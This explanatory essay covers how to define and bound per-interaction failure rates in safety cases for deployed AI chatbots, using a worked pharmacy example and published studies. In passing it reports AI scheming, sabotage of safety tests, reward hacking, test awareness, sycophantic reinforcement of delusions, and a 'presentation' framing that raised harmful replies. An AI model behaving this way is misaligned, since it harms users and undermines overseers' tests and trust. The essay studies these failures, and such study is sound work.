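# Setting acceptable failure probabilities per interaction in safety cases for deployed AI

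## What a safety case claims and where a probability enters it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In nuclear power, aviation and other industries where a malfunction can kill people, companies write safety cases to justify decisions such as opening a plant, and a reviewer or regulator then looks for faults in the case. Since about 2024, AI developers have begun to use the method for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. No chatbot that answers millions of messages will answer all of them harmlessly, so anyone who calls it acceptably safe has judged, stated or not, what probability of harm is acceptable in a single exchange.

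*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives are claims about outcomes, and the top-level claim is that the system is safe enough. The arguments give reasons to believe those claims, and the evidence supports the reasons. The scope sets the conditions under which all of this holds, namely who uses the system, for what, and with which safeguards running. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. To show otherwise, a developer cannot just follow a design standard or run the best available tests; it must also explain why doing so keeps people from harm.

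### A pharmacy chatbot

Suppose that an online pharmacy wants to put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about orders and about medicines sold without prescription. A much shortened safety case for one danger, wrong advice about doses, could look like this, with invented figures:

- Scope: adult customers of the pharmacy, asking in English about products it sells. The case lapses if the pharmacy changes the model or the filter described below.
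- Top-level claim: within that scope, the chatbot's advice on doses is acceptably safe.
- Argument: an excessive dose reaches a customer only if the model writes it and a filter, which compares every dose in a reply with the product's label, lets it through. Even then the customer has the label on the packet.
- Sub-claims: the model seldom writes an excessive dose; the filter stops nearly all of those it writes; few customers who read one come to harm; and the pharmacy has found every important way in which advice on doses can go wrong.
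- Evidence: engineers put 3,000 questions from past customer emails to the chatbot. The model wrote an excessive dose six times and the filter stopped all six. They also fed the filter 500 replies with planted errors, and it missed ten.

A safety case needs an argument linking its evidence to its claim, but this step is easy to skip. Three thousand old emails are evidence of safety only if future customers will ask much the same things, and the safety case must include a reason to expect that. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases from the standpoint of older safety engineering, finds no such argument in a published template on cyberattacks. The template bases its claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel attacks directly on evidence.

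### Hazard, failure, harm and risk

Safety engineers use several ordinary words in narrow senses. Feakins and colleagues define a hazard as a potential source of harm, following ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety terms. For the pharmacy, the hazard is advice about a medicine that is poisonous in excess, such as paracetamol. A failure is an output or action that breaks a stated safety requirement, which here means a reply that gives a dose above the maximum on the label. Harm is the injury, such as damage to a customer's liver, and severity is how bad that injury is.

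A failure may cause no harm, since many customers who read a wrong dose will check the packet or never take the tablets. Harm can also occur without a failure as the pharmacy has defined one. A customer may ask about paracetamol and then about a cold remedy that contains it, get two replies that each match the label, and overdose by following both. The filter would pass both replies. This is why the last sub-claim, that nobody has overlooked an important route to harm, is the hardest to support.

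A probability means little unless we state what it is measured over, such as one reply, one customer or one year. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Multiplying the two works reasonably well for comparing frequent nausea with rare liver failure, but it fails for the most extreme harms. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a deployed model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem to be infinite, and multiplying it by any probability above zero would still give an infinite risk. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) instead recommends a rule from civil aviation, which uses a grid of likelihood against severity and requires a more severe outcome to be less likely to be acceptable.

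### Where the numbers can go

A safety case doesn't need figures, but if it includes them, the most prominent place is the top-level claim. The pharmacy could replace "acceptably safe" with a limit, for example that wrong advice on doses will seriously harm fewer than one customer in a million per year. Both of the 2024 papers include such a limit as an illustration. In their sample case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of 1 in 10 million or more per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, which might mean thousands of deaths, over a "deployment window", the period for which an approval runs. If that window lasted a year, their limit would be 10,000 times looser than the one in the sample case, for disasters of roughly the same size. Neither group recommends its figure, so they aren't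 disagreeing, but the gap shows that "safe enough" can refer to very different limits.

A developer can also assign probabilities to the sub-claims and combine them into one for the main claim. In the pharmacy's tests, the model wrote an excessive dose in 1 reply out of 500, and the filter missed 1 in 50 of the planted errors. If the planted errors resemble the real ones, an excessive dose gets through in 1/500 × 1/50 of replies, or 1 in 25,000. This is the per-interaction failure probability, *p*. If 1 in 1,000 customers who receive such a reply is seriously injured, the probability of harm given failure, *q*, is 1/1,000, and *p* × *q* is one serious injury per 25 million replies. Clymer and colleagues treat such probabilities as optional. They draw a safety case in goal structuring notation, a flow chart of claims and the reasons that connect them, and the developer can attach a probability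 to each box and combine these into an overall estimate.

AI developers also publish many numerical test results, often with no limit to compare them against. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, cut the rate of scheming (the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend) from over 10% to under 1%. Nobody can tell from this result whether the remaining rate is acceptable, because that depends on a limit that someone has to set separately and on how closely the test resembles the work the model will do.

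A safety case should also state how confident the developer is in its claims. No excessive dose got past the filter in the 3,000 test questions, but a somewhat worse chatbot could produce the same result by luck. If the questions are a fair sample of what customers ask, the result shows with 95% confidence only that *p* is below about 1 in 1,000. The estimate of 1 in 25,000 is 25 times lower, and the difference depends on the assumption that planted errors look like real ones. A regulator who asks for 99% confidence instead of 95% wants more evidence of the same level of safety, whereas lowering the limit on *p* from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would require a safer chatbot. Buhl and colleagues think developers should explain how confident they are in each claim, including where their doubts can't be resolved by more sampling. For example, more test questions would not reveal the risk to the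 customer with the cold remedy, because the test would mark both of those replies correct.

### From nuclear plants to language models

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally meant following fixed design rules. Buhl and colleagues recount that a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that such rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of a whole system. The safety case developed as the alternative and later spread to aerospace, defence, healthcare and self-driving cars.

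Safety cases are widely used, and most practitioners think they work, but Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that they do. After the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would focus reviewers on how a system could fail. Clymer and colleagues want AI regulators to review a risk case from outside experts alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases.

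The two papers of 2024 set the pattern for safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four types. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, and a control argument is that it could not do so given the safeguards around it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause a catastrophe but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. A deference argument relies on the judgment of AI advisers, at least as credible as human decision-makers, that the system is safe. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the types in that order as models grew more powerful. Buhl and colleagues also began with inability and expected later cases to rely on safeguards or on how the system tends to use its abilities.

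These types of argument suit catastrophes better than everyday harms. Any model that can discuss paracetamol can state the wrong dose, so the pharmacy cannot make an inability argument. It has to argue from control and trustworthiness, and for a chatbot in daily use both arguments depend on how often the harm occurs.

Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that this literature starts too late in the development process. They say an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, with test flights only one step among many. A developer that only examines a finished model and finds nothing wrong has done the equivalent of the test flight alone. A clean test record is also weak evidence for a very low failure rate, so knowledge of how the engineers built the system may have to provide the remaining evidence.

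### Thresholds and verdicts in words

Feakins and colleagues observe that the vast majority of AI safety case analyses are qualitative. AI companies' own policies tend to be qualitative too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve such policies in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and gives their purpose as keeping risk at an "acceptable level". The policies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which describe things a model can do. A model that reaches one must have extra safeguards. A risk threshold, by contrast, is the probability of future harm at which a rule requires or permits some action.

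OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is typical. It defines High capabilities as those that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capabilities as those that could open unprecedented new ones. Before OpenAI deploys a model at the High level, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company had introduced safety cases by November 2026, but in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) each stage from training to release still depends on whether the combined protections are "sufficient", which, like "sufficiently minimize", is not expressed as a probability.

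The preference for capability thresholds has a practical reason. A company can test what a model can do before anyone uses it, whereas the probability of harm also depends on who the users are, what they try and how well the safeguards hold up. But Buhl and colleagues point out that a safety case built on capability thresholds must also justify those thresholds by explaining why a model below them is safe enough to deploy. It is hard to see how anyone could do that without some view of how probable harm is.

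Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) sets out three ways of arguing that a developer could deploy a hypothetical model even though it might be able to sabotage its own safety tests. Anthropic wrote that a safety case would ideally conclude with a bound on the probability of catastrophe. It declined to name a target, which would depend on information it did not yet have, or to put probabilities on the steps. One sketch, which relies on reading the model's internal workings, uses words where figures would go. Monitoring must catch concerning reasoning "with high probability", and the developers must withdraw the model if certain warning signals appear "more than a handful of times". Anthropic judged that none of the three arguments fully succeeds.

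A year later, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed a real model, Claude Opus 4, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They judged the risk that it would act on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not completely negligible". They were "moderately confident" that it had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. The report therefore gives both a probability and a degree of confidence, but in words. The team called it a risk report because "safety case" might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a level fixed in advance, which they did not claim. An internal review team and METR both endorsed the risk assessment but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. It is hard to tell how closely they agreed on the risk, since one reader may take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another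 1 in 100,000.

OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases on September 28, 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The fullest press account, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes a procedure in which a second team member writes a dissent looking for flaws in the safety case, any of the senior leaders reviewing it can veto the training run, and training pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* mentions "blocking thresholds" for models that recognise when they are being tested, but gives no values for them, and notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment. Neither account reports a figure for acceptable risk. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently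 Aligned*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the list but doubted that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worried about its reliance on enumerating risks, a larger version of the pharmacy's difficulty with its last sub-claim.

The headline claims in the outside assessments that followed in November don't include rates either. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces four statements about OpenAI's models that Apollo Research is to examine. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single counterexample would refute. That may be the right standard for subversion, but a public chatbot held to it for wrong answers would fail almost at once, and the developer would still have to decide how many wrong answers are too many.

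Describing the risk of catastrophe in words rather than numbers has some merit. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and a figure like 1 in 10 million can make a guess look like a measurement. Using words is much harder to defend for a system already serving customers, because its developer can count thousands of failures.

The pharmacy can count how often its chatbot gives a wrong dose, but it can't determine from that count what rate is acceptable. In older industries, laws and standards help to set the acceptable rate. Frontier AI has no well-established equivalent, as Feakins and colleagues note. A "risk owner", in practice usually the developer, decides whether to accept the remaining risk, while the customers bear the consequences. This leaves open what number the top-level claim should state, per what unit, and on whose authority.

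## What counts as a failure and what counts as one exposure

A failure probability can't be interpreted until the developer has said which outputs count as failures (the numerator) and which occasions count as exposures (the denominator). The pharmacy estimated that its chatbot states an excessive dose in 1 out of 25,000 replies to customers. If only one reply in ten mentions a dose, the same chatbot fails in 1 out of 2,500 replies about doses. Counting doses that are too low as failures would raise the rate again. The chatbot would be equally dangerous under all of these definitions.

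### From a faulty output to an injury

ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices, estimates the probability of harm by multiplying the chance that a hazardous situation arises by the chance that the situation leads to harm. A situation is hazardous when a hazard can reach a person. Wrong advice on a screen becomes a hazardous situation only when a customer believes it and is about to take the tablets.

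Suppose 1 in 20 customers who read an excessive dose would follow it without checking the packet, and 1 in 50 of those would be seriously injured. The hazardous situation then arises in 1/25,000 × 1/20 of replies, or 1 in 500,000, and leads to harm in 1 case in 50. This gives one serious injury per 25 million replies, the same as *p* × *q*, because *q* combines the probability that the customer follows the advice with the probability that doing so causes a serious injury.

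The two calculations agree only if every hazardous situation starts with a failure. The first step of ISO 14971 includes the case of the customer with the cold remedy, but *p* excludes it because both replies were correct. A safety case that starts from failures will therefore understate the risk unless it adds the harms that occur without a failure.

The steps also need different evidence. The pharmacy can find excessive doses in its chat logs, but it can't tell from them who took the tablets or ended up in hospital. AI developers often measure only the output. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 sets of safety tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the share of outputs that pass or fail. They warn that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does, and they prefer to call such results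 observed frequencies rather than probabilities.

### Narrow and broad definitions of failure

Even for outputs alone, the definition of failure can change the measured failure rate several-fold. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) describes a method that sends a model the same prompt many times and counts how often the reply fails. Broadwater used 90 prompts from 18 categories of risk, such as fraud and weapons, and collected 100 replies to each prompt. A separate language model then labelled every reply as safe, harmful, incoherent or a "non-refusal", meaning that the tested model did not explicitly turn down a harmful request.

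For two of the models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, Broadwater calculated the failure rate under three definitions:

| Definition | What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Gemma's rate relative to GPT-OSS's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Harmful replies | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 times |
| Medium | Harmful replies and non-refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 times |
| Broad | Harmful replies, non-refusals and incoherent replies | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 times |

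Gemma's failure rate jumps under the medium definition because it failed to refuse in 14% of its replies. GPT-OSS rarely failed to refuse, but 6% of its replies were incoherent, so its rate jumps only under the broad definition. Someone choosing between the models could use the same replies to report that Gemma fails 2.5 times or 11 times as often as GPT-OSS, depending on the definition.

The right definition of failure depends on the harm that the safety case is about. Incoherent text would annoy a pharmacy's customers but would be unlikely to poison them. Non-refusals are harder to classify. The labelling model was instructed to count even a safe, ethical answer as a non-refusal if it did not explicitly decline the harmful request, so some of Gemma's 14% may have been harmless. Broadwater checked 100 of the labels by hand and does not claim that they match expert judgment.

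Repeating each prompt matters because some prompts fail only occasionally. A prompt that fails 1 time in 20 will pass three tries in a row 86% of the time. A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), found that 82% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure in three tries, and that most estimates settled only after 20 to 50 tries.

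Both papers also conclude that shallow testing understates the risk, but the evidence for this is weaker. With three replies per prompt, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS scored 0.989, which makes them look almost equally safe. Applying the same scoring to Gemma's 100 replies per prompt gives about 0.88. Extra replies make an average more precise but don't systematically raise or lower it, so something other than the number of replies must account for most of the gap between Gemma's two scores.

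The definition should also specify the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. In a preliminary test of Gemma, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at a temperature of zero to 7.6% at a temperature of one. In the later comparison of four models, the rate barely changed for three, but for GPT-OSS it fell from about 8% to 3% as the temperature rose to 0.8. A developer can't assume that a rate measured at one temperature holds at another, or predict whether it will rise or fall.

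Broadwater converts the broad rates into about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS. These figures would apply to a service whose users sent only prompts like the 90 in the test. The rate in real use depends on the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs the system receives, and Broadwater accepts that the estimates hold only for the profile tested.

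Yu and colleagues propose correcting the share of harmful prompts that a model fails to refuse by multiplying it by the share of real queries of that kind. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of those about hate or toxicity. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm made up 5 in 10,000 queries and hate or toxicity 14 in 10,000. The corrected rates are about 1 and 7 per 100,000 queries, so a twofold difference in the test becomes roughly a sixfold difference in use. The correction assumes that real requests are about as hard to refuse as the test prompts, which a developer would have to check.

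### Messages, conversations, tasks, days and hours

A developer can count exposures by message, conversation, agent task, user-day (one person using the system on one day) or hour of operation, but each unit misses some failures.

Counting by message suits a failure that is complete in one reply, such as a wrong dose. It misses the case of the customer with the cold remedy, where the danger comes from two replies together. It also makes a chatbot look safer if it spreads its answers over more messages. If the pharmacy's chatbot began to split each answer into three replies, the number of replies would triple while the number of wrong doses stayed the same, so *p* would fall by two thirds.

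Counting by conversation can catch the failure in the cold remedy example if the customer asks both questions in the same conversation. But a conversation of three messages counts the same as one of 300, and a chatbot that repeats a wrong dose five times in one conversation is counted as failing only once. The developer also has to decide when a conversation ends, since a customer who comes back after lunch could be continuing the old one or starting another.

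For agents, which carry out a job in many steps using tools such as a browser or a database, the natural unit of exposure is the task. Suppose a pharmacy asks an agent to reorder stock, and the agent deletes some customers' allergy records before placing the correct order. A tester who looks only at the order will record a success. Tasks also vary in length, so a developer can lower the failure rate per task by splitting long jobs into short ones.

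The user-day is closer to what matters to an individual customer, and it can capture harms, such as lost sleep, that don't appear in any single conversation. However, someone who asks one question and someone who talks to the chatbot all night each count as one user-day. An hour of operation has a similar weakness, because a service may handle ten messages in one hour and ten thousand in the next.

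### Failure on demand and failure per hour

IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety (the engineering of equipment that must act correctly to keep people safe), measures failure per demand or per hour, depending on how often a safety function has to act. It uses the probability of dangerous failure on demand for functions that have to act no more than once a year, such as a valve that shuts off gas in an emergency. For functions that act more often or continuously, it uses the frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The standard's safety integrity levels set targets for both measures.

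The pharmacy's filter faces a demand whenever the model writes an excessive dose, which happens in 1 reply out of 500, and it fails on 1 demand in 50. At 1,000 replies an hour, it faces two demands an hour and lets an excessive dose through about once every 25 hours. If traffic doubles, that becomes once every 12.5 hours, although the filter still fails on only 1 demand in 50.

Under the standard's once-a-year rule, such a busy filter would have a limit on failures per hour. For a chatbot, however, a probability of failure per demand describes the product better, because it doesn't change with the number of customers. The pharmacy needs the hourly rate to know how many wrong doses to expect, and it can calculate that rate from the probability per demand and the traffic.

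A rate per hour fits better when an agent works for long periods without waiting for requests. An agent that controls the pharmacy's refrigerators overnight has no customer messages to count, and the medicines could spoil at any time. A monitor that must shut the agent down when it misbehaves still faces separate demands, so its limit should be per demand. An hourly limit also has to specify how fast the agent works, because a version that takes ten times as many actions in an hour has ten times as many chances to do damage.

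*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives an aviation example of converting a limit per flight hour into a limit per taxi operation. The system warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A malfunction counts as minor because the pilots are also watching for signs, and its limit is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Pai uses the figures from an earlier safety assessment, which divided that limit among the system's components and assumed four-hour flights with two signs each. The resulting limit for the sign detector is 2 failures per 10,000 taxi operations.

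The detector examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign and confirms the sign if it detects it in at least six. Pai calculates that the detector can miss the sign in 1 image out of 10 and still meet its limit. At that rate, it would miss the sign in seven or more of the 12 images, and so fail to confirm it, about once in 20,000 approaches. An error rate of 10% per image is therefore compatible with a very low rate per taxi operation, and would be misleading on its own.

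This conversion assumes that misses in different images are independent. If fog hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. In the worst case, where the detector misses the sign in either all 12 images or none, it would fail in 1 approach out of 10, which is 500 times the limit. Failures can also be correlated across replies in a conversation, because the model reads its earlier replies before it writes the next one.

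### Three missed mentions of self-harm

The choice of denominator had a large effect in an audit of Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 user conversations with Ash. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the other two are at Northwestern University and New York University.

The Ash chatbot can direct a user to a crisis line, and a separate classifier scans the user's messages and can display a banner with similar help. The audit counted a failure when a user showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and neither the chatbot nor the banner offered crisis resources.

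The researchers took 10,000 conversations each from September and December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share them. A language model checked each conversation four times for signs of risk. The researchers flagged September conversations with at least one positive result and December conversations with at least three. Two clinical psychologists then read the flagged conversations that the classifier had missed, and a third settled their disagreements.

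The language model flagged 800 conversations, of which the classifier had caught 456. Among the other 344, the psychologists found real signs of risk in 80. Ash had offered crisis resources in 77 of these, leaving three failures. All three were in the September batch and involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

Three failures are 0.015% of 20,000 conversations and 0.38% of the 800 that the language model flagged. The lower figure is the failure rate across all of Ash's conversations, and it would fall if more people used Ash to talk about everyday stress. The higher figure is closer to a probability of failure on demand, which matters more to a user who is thinking about self-harm.

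Even 0.38% is probably too low for that user. The psychologists found no risk in 264 of the flagged conversations, so at most 536 involved a real demand, and the failure rate among those was at least 0.56%. When the classifier missed a real risk and Ash was the only remaining safeguard, Ash failed in 3 of 80 cases, or nearly 4%. Stamatis and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because no psychologist read the conversations the language model hadn't flagged. The absence of failures in December doesn't show that Ash improved, since the stricter flagging rule could have hidden some.

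The three cases also show that a failure can fall well short of harm. One user typed only the letters "SH" in a final message. Another promised Ash to contact someone for help but did not receive a hotline number in that session. The third talked with Ash about an urge to self-harm and later wrote that the urge had gone away. That user had received crisis resources a week earlier and received them again three days later, so an audit that counted failures by user over two weeks would not have recorded one.

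Stamatis and colleagues describe the three as edge cases rather than true misses. That reading benefits Slingshot AI, although the researchers give enough detail for others to disagree. The definition also leaves out some possible harms, because a conversation counted as a success if the banner appeared, and no psychologist checked what Ash said next.

The researchers also ran Ash on published test sets and report that its failure rates for suicide and self-harm, between 0.4% and 11.3%, were far higher than in real use. These rates are hard to compare because the researchers ran the tests without the chatbot's classifier, and the tests counted harmful or overly direct answers, whereas the audit counted missing crisis resources.

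The 11.3% includes every direct answer in a test of 30 questions about suicide, each asked 100 times. Three questions that ask for help with suicidal thoughts, either the user's own or someone else's, account for about four fifths of Ash's direct answers, and answering those directly may well be right. The 0.4% is the share of harmful replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm written by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. That share rose to 10% when the testers added "This is for a presentation."

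The denominators also differ. Every test prompt concerned suicide or self-harm, while only a small minority of real conversations do. If we compare the 0.4% with the 0.38% for flagged conversations, the difference between testing and real use nearly disappears, but the two figures count different failures and may be close by coincidence.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Ash audited whole conversations but looked for one missing item in each. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article in *JMIR Mental Health*, Morrin (2026) argues that the most serious harms from chatbots often have no single point of failure. Users can drift over days or weeks into delusions or a suicidal crisis, sometimes without the chatbot writing anything overtly unsafe. For example, a chatbot may agree with a suspicious user a little more in each reply until the user is certain of something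 false. A reviewer could pass every reply and still miss the harm to the user.

Morrin cites several findings in support. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. When the company tested GPT-5 over 40 turns on suicide and self-harm, the August 2025 version gave fewer desirable responses as conversations grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable. Microsoft temporarily capped the length of Bing chatbot conversations after finding that long ones were more likely to stray from the intended tone. A limit on failures per message would give a developer no reason to adopt such a cap.

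The article therefore proposes the dialogue as the basic unit of evaluation. Testers would record when warning signs first appear, how they build up and whether the chatbot keeps trying to intervene. They would also compare short tests with much longer conversations, since a typical test has five turns and harmful exchanges can run to hundreds. Psychosis-bench, one of the tests Morrin describes, uses 12-turn scenarios and scores how far the model confirms a delusion or enables harm as each scenario develops.

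Researchers still could not determine *q* from transcripts alone, because two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, and a patient at high risk may say very little. Morrin wants researchers to ask users after a conversation how certain they are of their beliefs and whether they would consider evidence against them, and to link donated transcripts to users' health records. The article reports no new data, and its most serious examples are individual cases, including deaths that followed months of conversation. These cases show that a limit per message can miss grave harm, but we can't use them to estimate how often such harm occurs or how often the chatbot caused it.

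A per-message limit can also encourage the wrong behaviour. A chatbot that ends the conversation whenever someone mentions suicide would produce few unsafe replies. But Morrin points to research on psychotherapy and crisis lines in which abrupt endings were associated with worse outcomes or interrupted people's recovery. This is a reason not to count every refusal as safe, though it doesn't prove that a chatbot's refusal does similar damage.

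Limits on single replies remain useful where one reply can cause harm, and Morrin agrees that such checks are essential for acute hazards. An excessive dose or a set of instructions for self-harm is dangerous however well the rest of the conversation goes. Developers can find these failures in their logs and trace them to a faulty model or filter. They also need a limit on a longer unit for harm that builds up. The pharmacy could set one limit on replies that give an excessive dose and another on conversations whose replies together would lead a customer to exceed the daily maximum of any ingredient. The second limit would cover the case of the customer with the cold remedy if both questions came up in the same conversation.

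## How a small failure rate grows with use

Once a developer has defined a failure and chosen a unit of exposure, two formulas show how failures accumulate with use. If *p* is the probability of failure per interaction and *N* is the number of interactions, the expected number of failures is *N* × *p*. Each interaction avoids failure with probability 1 − *p*. If the interactions are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another, all of them avoid failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

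For a *p* of one in a million, the formulas give:

| Interactions | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Practically 100% |

If one interaction in a million produces a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output and the expected number are almost equal over a thousand interactions, but they differ over a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a million queries a day as an illustration and treats the chance of a harmful output as equal to the expected number, which is one. One a day is the right average, but about 37% of days would have no harmful output and 8% would have three or more.

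A failure is practically certain over a billion interactions, so only the number of failures is worth forecasting. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that language models process billions of queries daily. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure rate means thousands of failures a day.

### One user's risk and everyone's risk

The pharmacy estimated that its chatbot causes one serious injury per 25 million replies. A customer who receives 20 replies a year therefore has a 1 in 1.25 million chance of serious injury that year. This is the individual risk, the chance that a particular person is harmed in a stated period. Societal risk is the expected number and size of harms across everyone exposed. With 100,000 such customers, the pharmacy should expect about one serious injury every 12 years. If an international chain with 100 million such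 customers adopted the same chatbot, it should expect 80 a year.

Each customer of the chain faces the same risk from the chatbot as a customer of the pharmacy did, 1 in 1.25 million. Someone deciding whether to ask it about cough syrup can reasonably ignore that risk, but a regulator responsible for all 100 million customers can't ignore the 80 injuries that result from the same *p* and *q*.

A safety case that quotes only the risk to a typical customer also understates the risk to heavy users. A carer who asks the chatbot about a relative's medicines 20 times a day receives 7,300 replies a year, so the risk that at least one of them causes a serious injury is about 1 in 3,400 over the year.

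### A small share of a very large user base

The number of people in a dangerous situation grows with use in the same way. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The post doesn't give a number of people, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) cite the same weekly total in *VERA-MH*, a test of how safely chatbots respond to suicidal users. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports 1.2 million conversations instead, but OpenAI's percentage refers to users, who can each have several such conversations in a week.

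OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people. Some of them are among the 1.2 million, so we can't add the two figures.

A bad reply could be dangerous for these people, and the figures don't show how many received one. If 1 in 1,000 of the 1.2 million did, that would be 1,200 people a week.

OpenAI's updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Applying the 9% failure rate to 1.2 million people would probably greatly overestimate the number of failures.

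The 1.2 million figure is uncertain. OpenAI compares its detection system to a test for a rare disease, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is highly accurate. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the other users would add about 800,000 people to the count. Missed cases would make the count too low. OpenAI says its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

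### Faults that every copy shares

The expected number of failures is *N* × *p* whether or not the failures are independent. The formula for the probability of at least one failure does assume independence, and copies of a language model don't fail independently. If one copy of a chatbot gets a question wrong, the others probably will too, because they all run the same model. Pharmacists, by contrast, make different mistakes because they trained in different places and get tired at different times.

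Suppose the pharmacy is choosing between two new versions of its chatbot. Version A gives an excessive dose in one reply in a million, at random. Version B has a 1% chance of containing a product data error that makes it fail in one reply in 10,000, and otherwise it never fails. The pharmacy can't tell before release whether the error is there, so its estimate of *p* for version B is 1/100 × 1/10,000, which is also one in a million.

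Over a million replies, the expected number of failures is one for both versions. Version A has a 63% chance of failing at least once but will almost never fail more than five times. Version B has a 1% chance of failing at all, but if it does, about 100 replies will contain an excessive dose. Over a billion replies, version A would almost certainly fail between 900 and 1,100 times, while version B would either never fail or fail about 100,000 times. A limit on the average *p* would accept both versions or reject both.

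OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was. Every conversation that passes through the same classifier is exposed to the same weakness, so a classifier that performs well on average can still miss one kind of message nearly every time.

One advantage of sharing is that a developer can correct the fault in every copy at once. If the pharmacy withdrew version B after the third complaint, most of the 100 failures would never happen. The damage from a shared fault therefore depends heavily on how soon someone notices it, which *p* does not measure.

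A shared fault can also make a forecast of *p* inaccurate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply, and used the share of bad replies to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. Their predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing the task as intended). They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. Over a billion replies, the predicted rate gives 17,000 cases and the measured rate gives 352,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, such as differences in how tools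 behaved, so better engineering might reduce them.

### Risk concentrated in a few questions and users

An average *p* can also hide large differences between questions. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot answers everything correctly except questions about one obscure antihistamine, for which it always gives an excessive dose. If one question in a million is about this antihistamine, *p* is one in a million, yet every customer who asks about it gets a dangerous answer. If a newspaper then recommends the product and it comes up in one question in a thousand, *p* rises to one in a thousand even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

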